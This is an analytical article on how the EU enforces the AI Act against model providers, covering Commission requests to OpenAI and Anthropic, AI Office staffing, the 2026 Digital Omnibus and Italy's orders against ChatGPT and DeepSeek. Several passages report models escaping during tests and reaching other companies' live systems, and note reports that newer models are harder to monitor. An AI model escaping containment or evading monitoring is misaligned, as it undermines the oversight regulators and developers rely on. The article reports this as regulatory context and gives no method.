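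The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, for a broader check on providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the Commission's letters were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Under EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine, but the AI Act has no such exception. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by Stan, says refusing a request is "finable on its own".

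Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies that received the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Not every provider received a letter. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already held close talks with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

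The hacking incidents led to separate questions in the autumn. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office made the demand because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

More detail about the Commission's questions emerged in November. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. These may have been follow-up questions, or the press may only then have learned what the October requests contained.

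On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission has therefore publicly used only its mildest powers. It does not appear to have opened an evaluation under Article 92, asked a provider to take measures, made a provider's commitments binding or fined one. The published summary of the Board's November meeting mentions no consultation about an evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept selling their models in the EU.

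If a formal case opens in December or January, five or six months after the Hugging Face incident, that would not be obviously slow compared with enforcement of the Digital Services Act. That law's main duties for the largest online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X that December and fined it two years later.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

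The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Because both companies' models broke out during tests, Euronews asks in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission has a stronger argument if a model was already on sale when it escaped. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, and an exemption for work before release is a poor fit for such a model. The Commission could also cite the code of practice, which both companies signed and which requires security measures throughout a model's life. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law's scope, so it could at best support the Commission's argument.

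It might also argue that a test that reaches other companies' live systems is no longer just a test. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". But the Act defines this as the temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and a model's accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

If the exemption applies, the Commission probably cannot fine the companies for the escapes themselves, but it could still investigate whether the weaknesses that allowed the escapes also affect models on the market. The companies have a serious legal argument, and a careful regulator might spend months on it before opening a case, a delay that outsiders could not distinguish from political hesitation.

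### Nobody can make the Commission decide

Under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101, the Commission or the AI Office "may" act. These articles set no deadline for assessing a provider's replies, opening an evaluation or requesting a measure. The main time limit is the five-year period for imposing a fine.

Pioneer could take the Commission to court over maize 1507 because the law entitled it to a decision on its application, but nobody is entitled to have an AI model investigated. A company that builds on the model can complain, and a national regulator can ask the Commission to use its powers, but neither can force it to investigate. To sue the Commission successfully for failing to act, a government would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act. That would be difficult because the AI Act says only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

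The European Commission responds to concerns about inaction by saying that much of its work happens without formal decisions. It calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they are meant to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. It reserves formal powers for cases where these talks are not sufficient. On this view, the lack of fines or evaluations is weak evidence of whether supervision works.

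Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew, when the Commission could not yet fine them. But the talks are confidential, so outsiders can't check which practices changed or whether they would have changed anyway. In the most serious cases known so far, the AI Office found that voluntary disclosure was not enough. The months it took to get access to Mythos also suggest that companies cooperate more slowly when they face no penalty for refusing.

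### Staff

To act quickly, the Commission needs staff to read the replies and test the models. The AI Office has grown since early 2025, when Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had opposed leaving foundation models to self-regulation, called it "massively understaffed". Voss counted about 85 staff, including about 30 working on implementing the AI Act, and wanted more than 200. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute had more than 150 people at the time but no comparable law to enforce.

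Later in 2025, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office planned to hire 53 more to handle the extra work of centralising enforcement.

The hiring seems to have fallen behind. In June 2026, Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It would have had at least 160 if it had filled all 35 posts by the end of 2025 and kept its existing staff. Müller had asked, after the news about Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

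Just before enforcement began, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models had 71 people in total, and that about 40 more positions would become available during 2027. The two reports probably describe the same new posts, in which case most of the new staff had not started when enforcement began.

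The two units would have about 111 people if every post were filled, and some of them work on AI systems rather than models. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising models alone. It campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral, but the gap is large enough that the Office would also fall short of a more modest target.

AI agents may widen that gap. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that overseeing agents requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. They also doubt that occasional checks are enough for systems that act with little supervision. The Commission, for example, learned about the July incidents from the companies, and several months later it was still asking how many there had been.

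In November 2026, members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper signed an open letter with researchers and campaign groups, including Pour Demain. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about their computing power and test results.

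They addressed the letter to the European Council, where the heads of national governments meet, although governments decide none of these cases. Governments do influence the Office's funding. The Council and Parliament adopt the EU's annual budget together, and if they cannot agree, the EU runs on monthly instalments based on the previous year's budget. Governments that wanted weaker supervision could therefore hold back new posts. This would be a slow and clumsy way to protect a particular company, because it would affect every case the Office handles.

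### Pressure from the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the US government has already threatened the EU over its treatment of American technology firms. According to Stan, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. Such tariffs would hurt exporters across Europe, so even national governments with no view on AI have a reason to ask the Commission for restraint.

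In an earlier case against Google, trade concerns delayed a fine but did not prevent it. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine the company over its advertising business when Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for trade, objected because of tariff talks with the United States, Reuters reported at the time. The Commission held the decision back for a few days and then fined Google €2.95 billion.

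There is no public sign that American pressure has slowed enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, when the tariff threat was still recent. But a request for information carries little political risk. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a better test of whether the pressure is having an effect, and a large fine would be a better test still. Political tensions may also have eased since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach.

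### A regulator inside a political institution

The AI Office could not resist such pressure by itself because it is part of the Commission, a political body with many other interests, including trade and industrial policy. Within the Office, some units promote European AI while others supervise it. The Commission lists separate units for AI safety, compliance, innovation, and excellence in AI and robotics.

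The AI Act requires national regulators to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Neither rule applies to the AI Office, whose staff answer to a commissioner.

Each national government proposes one of the 27 commissioners, whom Parliament must approve as a group. Under the EU treaties, the Commission decides by a majority of its members, so if a large fine came to a vote, at least 14 commissioners would have to support it. Abstentions would not count towards the 14. With fewer votes, the Commission would not impose the fine, and the model would stay on sale.

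This is the closest thing to a national vote in an individual case against a provider. Representatives in the AI Committee speak for their governments and follow their instructions, but the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government and forbid governments to try to influence them. In practice, commissioners usually decide by consensus, and a government with a concern can still find a sympathetic commissioner. To stop a decision, however, it would need to persuade many commissioners from other countries, or a few very influential ones.

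Supporters of the present arrangement can point to competition law, which the Commission has enforced for decades under the same kind of political leadership, fining large European companies as well as American ones. A separate agency would also have faced legal limits, because the Court of Justice restricts how much discretion EU legislators can give to agencies. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use would have large economic consequences, so there is a reasonable case that somebody answerable to Parliament should make that decision.

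Those are good reasons to let the Commission decide, but weaker reasons to let it keep a case open without explanation. A deadline for assessing replies, or a duty to publish reasons for closing a case, would make stalling harder without creating a new agency.

### One regulator instead of 27

The strongest argument for central enforcement is expertise. If the EU divided the 71 people in the two main units equally among the member states, each would get fewer than three. Every national regulator would then have to test the same models and compete for the same specialists. A provider could receive 27 sets of questions about one incident, and might then receive conflicting orders.

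The GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. For many large American technology firms that is Ireland, so the speed of enforcement across the EU has often depended on one national office. Under the AI Act, a government cannot attract a model provider by promising lenient supervision, because the Commission supervises the provider instead of the national regulator. However, nobody else can step in if the Commission hesitates.

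### Where the Commission needs national help

Article 88 of the AI Act preserves "the division of competences between Member States and the Union" (ai-act-law.eu). This division matters when a provider refuses to cooperate, because the EU has no police or bailiffs of its own. In competition cases, Commission inspectors can search a company's offices, and national authorities must help if the company resists. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission enter premises, but it can fine a provider that withholds documents or access to its model.

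If a provider doesn't pay a fine, the Commission depends on a member state to collect it. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an authority designated by the government checks only that the decision is authentic, so the government can't lawfully reconsider whether the provider deserved the fine. Collection then follows the country's ordinary civil procedure, and only the Court of Justice can suspend it. Slow national courts could still delay payment, and collection would be harder if the provider kept few assets in the EU.

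The Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU. EU cybersecurity law requires companies in many important sectors to report serious incidents to national authorities, so those authorities may be able to tell the Commission about victims that the AI companies have missed.

The Commission would depend most on national governments if a provider ignored a request to withdraw its model. It could fine the provider, but Articles 91 to 94 and 101 include no procedure for cutting off access. The Digital Services Act allows the Commission, in serious cases, to ask a national regulator to seek a court order temporarily blocking a service. The AI Act's provisions on model providers include no similar procedure. A reluctant government could therefore make a withdrawal harder to enforce, but only against a company willing to defy the Commission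 and risk its EU business.

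## The 2026 amendment on AI systems built on a provider's own model

Most people use a frontier model through a product such as ChatGPT, and the AI Act regulates the product separately from the model. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI made the AI Office the only authority that enforces the Act against many of these products. Member state governments have no vote on how the Office handles these products, but they voted on the amendment and used their influence to obtain exceptions.

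### Two regulators for one chatbot

Under the 2024 Act, the Commission supervised models and national authorities supervised most of the systems built on them. When the same company had developed both the model and the system, the original Article 75 also gave the Commission's AI Office powers over the system. But it didn't expressly end the national authorities' powers over such systems, and it gave little detail on how the Office should use its own.

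Suppose a new version of ChatGPT manipulated vulnerable users into harmful decisions, which the Act prohibits. The fault might lie in the model's training or in the instructions OpenAI gives the model in ChatGPT. Without the amendment, the Commission would have had the model's documentation while a national authority investigated the chatbot, and each might have needed the other's evidence.

In the text that the Council of the EU and Parliament adopted, Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

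- those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group;
- those that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which under the Digital Services Act means one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group: those related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices; safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids; systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions; and systems for the administration of justice. They also supervise companies that only use a system, unless the company belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

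The table applies these rules to ChatGPT and some invented products.

| Case | Who enforces the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public | AI Office | OpenAI makes both model and system |
| OpenAI sells a recruitment tool built on its own model | AI Office | Recruitment is not among the exceptions |
| A start-up sells a similar tool built on OpenAI's model | National authority | Different companies make model and system |
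| A retailer answers customers with ChatGPT | National authority, for the retailer's duties | The retailer only uses the system |
| OpenAI sells a medical device built on its own model | National authority | The device has its own safety law |
| Microsoft puts a chatbot built on OpenAI's model into its search engine, Bing | AI Office | Bing is a very large search engine |

The two recruitment tools could carry the same risks and still have different supervisors. Germany objected to this during the negotiations, arguing that the supervisor should depend on a system's risk rather than on who developed its model. The legislators answer, in the recitals of the Council of the EU's signed text, that supervising the model and the system together makes enforcement more coherent. That is a good argument for ChatGPT, where the same facts may matter to both investigations, but a weaker one for a small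 company that trains a modest general-purpose model and sells one niche product in one country.

### What national authorities can still do

Paragraph 1d requires the AI Office to notify the authority responsible for a national market before restricting a system on that market or withdrawing it. If the Office planned to restrict a chatbot made by Mistral, France would learn of this in advance and could argue against it. But the paragraph gives France no veto and sets no waiting period.

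An authority that wants the AI Office to act can send a reasoned request under paragraph 2a. The request must name the company, describe the facts and explain which rules the authority suspects it has broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months of receiving it, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. The system would stay on sale in the meantime.

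No such deadline exists for models. If the AI Office missed the deadline for systems, a government could probably sue for a reply, but it could not force the Office to investigate. The request must also go through the country's single point of contact. Marcelin found that most countries were still missing from the Commission's list of these contacts in March 2026. A government that has not named one may be unable to use the procedure.

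Under paragraph 1b, national authorities must also help the AI Office, including with inspections. Paragraph 1c requires the national market surveillance authority to assist whenever an investigation involves access to a public body's data or AI system. This involves the authority in sensitive cases but gives it no right to stop them.

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers only the AI Act. A data protection authority can still enforce the GDPR against the same chatbot.

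### Stronger powers over systems than over models

Articles 75a to 75d set out how the AI Office supervises these systems. Its powers over them are broader in several respects than its powers over models.

| Power | Over a model | Over a system under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter company premises | No | Yes |
| Fine a company for breaking a binding commitment | Not listed as a ground | Yes |
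| Impose daily penalties | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine for a large company | 3% of annual turnover | 3%, or 7% for prohibited practices |
| Have access to an online service blocked | No procedure | Yes, as a last resort against a serious risk |

The last power comes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website. If OpenAI ignored an order to withdraw ChatGPT, the Commission could try to have the chatbot blocked, but other companies could still sell products that use the same model.

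The Commission needs a breach of the rules on systems, or a serious risk from the system itself, to use these powers, so it can't simply use them to fill the gaps in its powers over models. Poor protection of a model's weights, for instance, breaches Article 55, which covers models rather than systems such as chatbots. But some of the rules on systems apply directly to popular products. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Under the Act, only the AI Office can enforce that ban against OpenAI for ChatGPT.

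A government could cause the most delay during inspections. If a company obstructs one, the national authority must help the inspectors and, where appropriate, call the police. National law may also require a judge's permission. The judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but may not question the need for the inspection or demand the AI Office's file. A government that wanted to protect a domestic company could delay its help. That would break EU law, but the Commission might need a long court case to prove it, and the product would normally stay on sale throughout.

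### The draft rules of autumn 2026

Some procedural details are still missing. In October, the Commission began consulting on a draft regulation that resembles the rules for models on two points. According to Rijo, six kinds of investigative step would restart the time limit for imposing a fine, and companies would see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers.

In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft. The Institute asks for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties over time limits.

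The draft is due to go to the AI Committee, although Article 75d(3), which allows the Commission to adopt it, does not mention a committee vote. The provision on labelling codes, by contrast, expressly requires a committee vote for common rules. If the governments deadlocked, the Commission could argue that the law never required their approval. A government could reply that implementing acts normally need member-state control and that the Commission itself chose to hold a vote.

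The AI Office could manage without the new rules for quite some time, so a vote that took a few extra months would do little to protect a company. The amendment itself sets the five-year limit, which would give the Office until August 2031 to fine a company for an infringement that ended in August 2026. The Office would lack the list of steps that extend this period. Article 75d already lets it set the terms of access to the file if it and the company can't agree.

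### A check before sale, for a few systems

Of these rules, paragraph 1e comes closest to a GMO authorisation. It makes the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing certain high-risk systems before they go on the market. If a system fails, its provider cannot sell it in the EU.

The paragraph covers systems under the AI Office's supervision that need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Most high-risk systems don't, because the Act lets their providers do the assessment themselves. According to Recital 43 in the Council of the EU's text, among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessment. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by physical features, or infer their emotions. Products such as medical devices may also need an outside assessment, but AI systems related to such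 products remain under national supervision even when they are built on the provider's own model.

ChatGPT in its ordinary form therefore needs no assessment under paragraph 1e. If OpenAI used its own model to build a tool that detects shoppers' emotions from their faces, that tool might need one. OpenAI could still assess the tool itself if it fully applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements. No complete set of these standards exists yet, but as more are published, fewer biometric systems will need an outside assessment.

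The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which are testing organisations approved by national authorities, rather than to the AI Office. The provider pays them directly. Governments do not vote on the result, but they control the supply of notified bodies. Without a qualified one, the assessment could not go ahead and the product would be delayed. But a notified body can work for customers throughout the EU, so governments could create a bottleneck only if practically all of them withheld approval.

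During the negotiations, Spain objected that the Commission would both assess systems before sale and police them afterwards. Spain wanted the Commission to meet the same independence requirements as any notified body, with experts from the member states checking that it did. The final law doesn't go that far, but it removes part of the conflict by requiring the Commission to use notified bodies, which the Commission's proposal had only allowed.

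Paragraph 1e has been in force since 27 July 2026, but it will have no practical effect until 2 December 2027, when the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk begin to apply. Systems already on sale by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

### What governments asked for

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. Its version already gave the AI Office exclusive competence, with one exception for products that have their own safety laws, and left the Office's investigative powers and fines to a later implementing act. Governments objected to much of this in written comments, collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

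Austria was the firmest opponent, arguing that independent national authorities must supervise the AI used by police, border guards and courts, and that the AI Office was not politically independent. The Netherlands feared that nobody would act if the Office declined a case, and that the Office's workload would grow as general-purpose models became easier to build. Estonia wanted to limit the Office to cross-border cases. Ireland wanted it to act on large platforms only if the platform's home country, often Ireland itself, had not acted.

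Germany supported central supervision of large platforms and of systems from providers of systemic-risk models, but not the loss of specialised regulators such as financial supervisors. Poland worried about the Commission's access to public bodies' data. Sweden wanted national authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would disrupt their own work, and France reserved its position on the whole group of articles.

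By a rough calculation, these eight countries together have about half of the EU's population, which is more than enough to block a law in the Council. This gave them bargaining power, but a reservation is not a threat to vote against a law, and the eight wanted different things.

The draft of 17 April, which the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) reproduces, shows the results. By February the Council's text had excluded critical infrastructure. The April draft also excluded police, border authorities, financial institutions and the administration of justice. These exceptions are narrower than some governments wanted. If OpenAI supplies a system to a police force, the AI Office still supervises OpenAI, because the exception covers only systems that the police provide. Estonia and Ireland did not get their main requests, and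 the final articles give national authorities no express right to refuse assistance.

The Council, including governments that disliked centralisation, also widened the Commission's proposal in one respect. The original wording covered a model and a system from "the same provider", so a company might have avoided the rule by putting its chatbot business into a separate subsidiary. The Council extended the rule to companies in the same group.

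They also replaced the planned implementing act on investigations and fines with detailed articles in the law itself. This gave them control over the wording during negotiations, but they gave up a later committee vote. Germany questioned whether so much detail was necessary, while Estonia argued that powers of investigation and penalties were too important for the Commission to define afterwards.

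### Parliament's attempt to keep national regulators involved

Parliament approved its negotiating position on 25 March 2026 and began talks with the Council the next day. It wanted to end the AI Office's exclusive powers so that national authorities could step in when the Office took no action. The Council's position had kept those powers exclusive, so Parliament was seeking a larger role for national regulators than their own governments had agreed to.

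The Council of the European Union listed this among five disputes for a meeting on 28 April. The table shows four of them.

| Issue | Council | Parliament | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's competence over systems | Exclusive | Not exclusive | Exclusive |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | Keep under the AI Act's main rules | Move all to the product laws | Move machinery only |
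| Deadline for existing generative systems to mark AI content | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for national regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test schemes | 2 December 2027 | Earlier | 2 August 2027 |

The four-month deadline for answering national requests was probably a concession to Parliament, which lost on exclusivity. The deadline was not in the April draft but is in the final law. It partly addresses the Dutch worry about an inactive AI Office, since national authorities still can't intervene but can demand an explanation.

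In April the Council suggested letting the Commission limit the Act's requirements by implementing act where a product law already gave equivalent protection. The final law uses delegated acts instead, which governments can't stop if they are divided. Governments accepted this change, perhaps because most of them wanted the simplification.

Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June. Ambassadors approved it on 24 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June at a meeting of employment and health ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). Ministers from any policy field can formally adopt a text that the ambassadors have agreed on. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed.

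### The postponed high-risk rules

Time pressure helped the negotiators agree. Without a new law by 2 August 2026, the original rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III would have applied from that day. Governments had told the Council's presidency in February that they wanted a quick agreement, and Finland warned against adding subjects that could delay it. Blocking the law over Article 75 would have kept the old division of powers, but companies would have faced the high-risk rules before the standards were ready.

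The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it decided that enough standards and guidance were available, depending on the type of system. The proposal also set final dates in case that decision came late. The Council removed the Commission's power to choose the date and kept only the final dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (16 months later than planned) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (a year later). Denmark and Ireland both welcomed the certainty, and the final law kept the Council's change. The amendment did not postpone the duties of model providers.

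The missing standards only partly explain the delay. Recital 40 also cites the late establishment of national authorities, which was the governments' responsibility. Governments missed the legal deadline for establishing them, then took part in amending the law to allow for the consequences. The delay did not require a committee deadlock, and the systems that the postponed rules would have covered can stay on sale in the meantime.

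## National orders against chatbots: Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, sixteen months before the AI Act entered into force, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The Garante acted under the GDPR and did not need a vote in Brussels or another country's agreement. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a national regulator can still stop a chatbot that the AI Act assigns to the AI Office, but this has become much harder when the company has an office in the EU.

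### Four weeks without ChatGPT

A bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an investigation, and ten days after the bug its president issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit a company's use of personal data temporarily or permanently. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI didn't check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

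Legally, the order concerned data processing rather than the chatbot itself. But OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for Italians without processing what they typed, so it blocked access from Italy. The order did not cover products other companies had built on the same models, such as the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing.

Italy's data protection authority made this decision independently of the government, which could not reverse it. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini publicly called the block disproportionate. Because data protection authorities are independent, a government also can't order its authority to stop a chatbot.

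The Garante's panel spoke to OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April and set out its terms six days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the Garante would suspend the order once it had done so. The main ones were to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training;
- let people object to that use;
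- correct false information about people, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible;
- base its training on consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with users;
- ask users in Italy for their age.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media and submit a plan for stricter age checks. It reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

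None of the conditions required OpenAI to test the model for dangerous capabilities. An authority worried that a chatbot helps with cyberattacks could act only if it found a breach of data protection law, and the company could bring back the same model once it fixed the breach.

### How Italy lost its case against OpenAI

The Garante continued its investigation, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court held that Italy no longer had jurisdiction over the case and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

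The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. If such a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act against it on its own territory. The GDPR requires the company to appoint a representative in the EU, but a representative does not count as an establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it could have satisfied Italy and still faced a ban in France for different reasons.

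Once a company has an establishment in an EU country, that country's regulator becomes its lead authority. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. But according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante had begun formal proceedings three weeks earlier.

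The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it sent Ireland only the documents on those that were continuing. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. In the court's view, a pending case moves to the lead authority unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. If jurisdiction depended on the kind of infringement, a court would have to examine the merits before it could determine which authority was competent. Other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

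A single judge at a first-instance court issued the ruling and split the legal costs because the questions were new. If other courts follow it, a company under investigation can move its case by opening an office in a country with a slower or more lenient regulator. The judge made no finding that OpenAI had intended this.

### What remains once there is a lead authority

The other authorities keep two powers. They can handle complaints about matters that substantially affect people only in their own country (Article 56(2)), and they can take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months (Article 66). If a new version of ChatGPT began leaking Italian users' conversations, the Garante could probably still stop it for those three months. After that, the Garante would need Ireland to act or the EDPB to issue an urgent binding decision.

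The EDPB takes such urgent decisions by simple majority within two weeks. In 2023, Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from some targeted advertising, and the EDPB then required Ireland's authority to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. In ordinary disputes with a lead authority, the EDPB first needs a two-thirds majority. If it can't reach one in time, a simple majority is enough, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. The regulators therefore can't leave a case undecided for lack of a majority, as governments did with maize 1507. After one dispute with the EDPB's other members in 2021, Ireland's authority had to fine WhatsApp far more than it had planned.

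A lead authority can itself delay a chatbot's release. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish authority said it had not received enough information about data protection. Bard launched there a month later. Google did not need authorisation, but the delay affected European users in the same way as a wait for authorisation.

Legislators have also been changing data protection law. A regulation adopted in late 2025 will set deadlines for lead authorities in cross-border investigations from April 2027, which should reduce delays by slow regulators. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that AI training can rest on legitimate interest. This would weaken the Garante's 2023 objection that training lacked a legal basis, but not its objections about false information and children.

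### DeepSeek's refusal

The Chinese company DeepSeek attracted millions of users in January 2025 with a chatbot that rivalled American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 28 January, after a complaint from the Italian consumer organisation Altroconsumo, the Garante asked the company what data it collected, why, and where it stored them. The app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores the next day. ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025) quotes Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, as saying he did not know whether this "was down to us or not".

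DeepSeek had 20 days to answer but replied by 30 January, claiming that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. People in Italy could still open the chatbot's website, according to D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. The Garante therefore concluded that the GDPR applied, and objected that DeepSeek had no EU representative and stored personal data in China. The ChatGPT order had been temporary, but this one had no end date and would last until DeepSeek fixed the problems.

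The order against DeepSeek seems to have achieved less than the one against OpenAI. In January 2026, DeepSeek settled a separate case with the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, about warning users of false answers. *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company promised to show warnings in Italian to users with an Italian internet address, which suggests that people in Italy could still reach the chatbot. OpenAI had offered to cooperate within days, but a company that denies the law applies to it may stop offering its service only if someone else cuts off access. Berlin's data protection commissioner tried this in June 2025 by calling on Apple and Google to ban DeepSeek from their app stores.

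The AGCM could act because the AI Act also leaves consumer law in place. It threatened DeepSeek with a fine of up to €10 million if the company broke its promises. It also closed investigations into Mistral and Nova AI, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. Mistral agreed to clearer warnings and terms of service, and its chatbot stayed available.

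The EDPB coordinated the authorities but did not impose an EU-wide ban on either chatbot. It set up a task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the Italian order, mainly to exchange information, and extended it to other AI services in February 2025, after the DeepSeek order.

Neither Italian order removed a model from the market. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an Italian company could run the model on its own servers without sending data to China. The EDPB advised in December 2024 that an authority might, if proportionate, order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. No authority appears to have ordered this for a frontier model, and an order to the developer would not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

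### Other ways for one country to act

| Route | Main condition | What it can stop | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR order | Breach of data protection law | A service and, in principle, a model | ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| AI Act, Articles 79 to 81 | Risky system that breaks the Act | A system | No public case |
| AI Act, Article 82 | High-risk system that is dangerous despite complying | A system | No public case |
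| Ban on government devices | Government's decision about its own staff | Official use | DeepSeek in several countries |
| National security law | Security risk and a proportionate response | Sensitive uses, perhaps a model | Telecoms equipment |
| Article 114 TFEU | New evidence and a problem specific to the country | Whatever the approved national law covers | GMOs, unsuccessfully |

#### Risky systems under the AI Act

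Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act let a national market surveillance authority ban an AI system in its own country first and have the ban reviewed afterwards. For example, if a small company used another company's model to build an app that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, and sold it in Spain despite the Act's new ban on such systems, the Spanish authority could ban the app there before the review.

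The Spanish authority would evaluate the app and give the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. If the company did nothing, Spain would ban the app on its own market and notify the Commission and the other countries. If Spain notified them on 1 February 2027, they would have until 3 March to object. If nobody objected, the ban would count as justified, and the other national authorities would have to restrict the app too. If any authority objected, the Commission would decide by 2 April whether the ban was justified. For breaches other than prohibited practices, the limits are three months for objections and six months for the Commission's decision.

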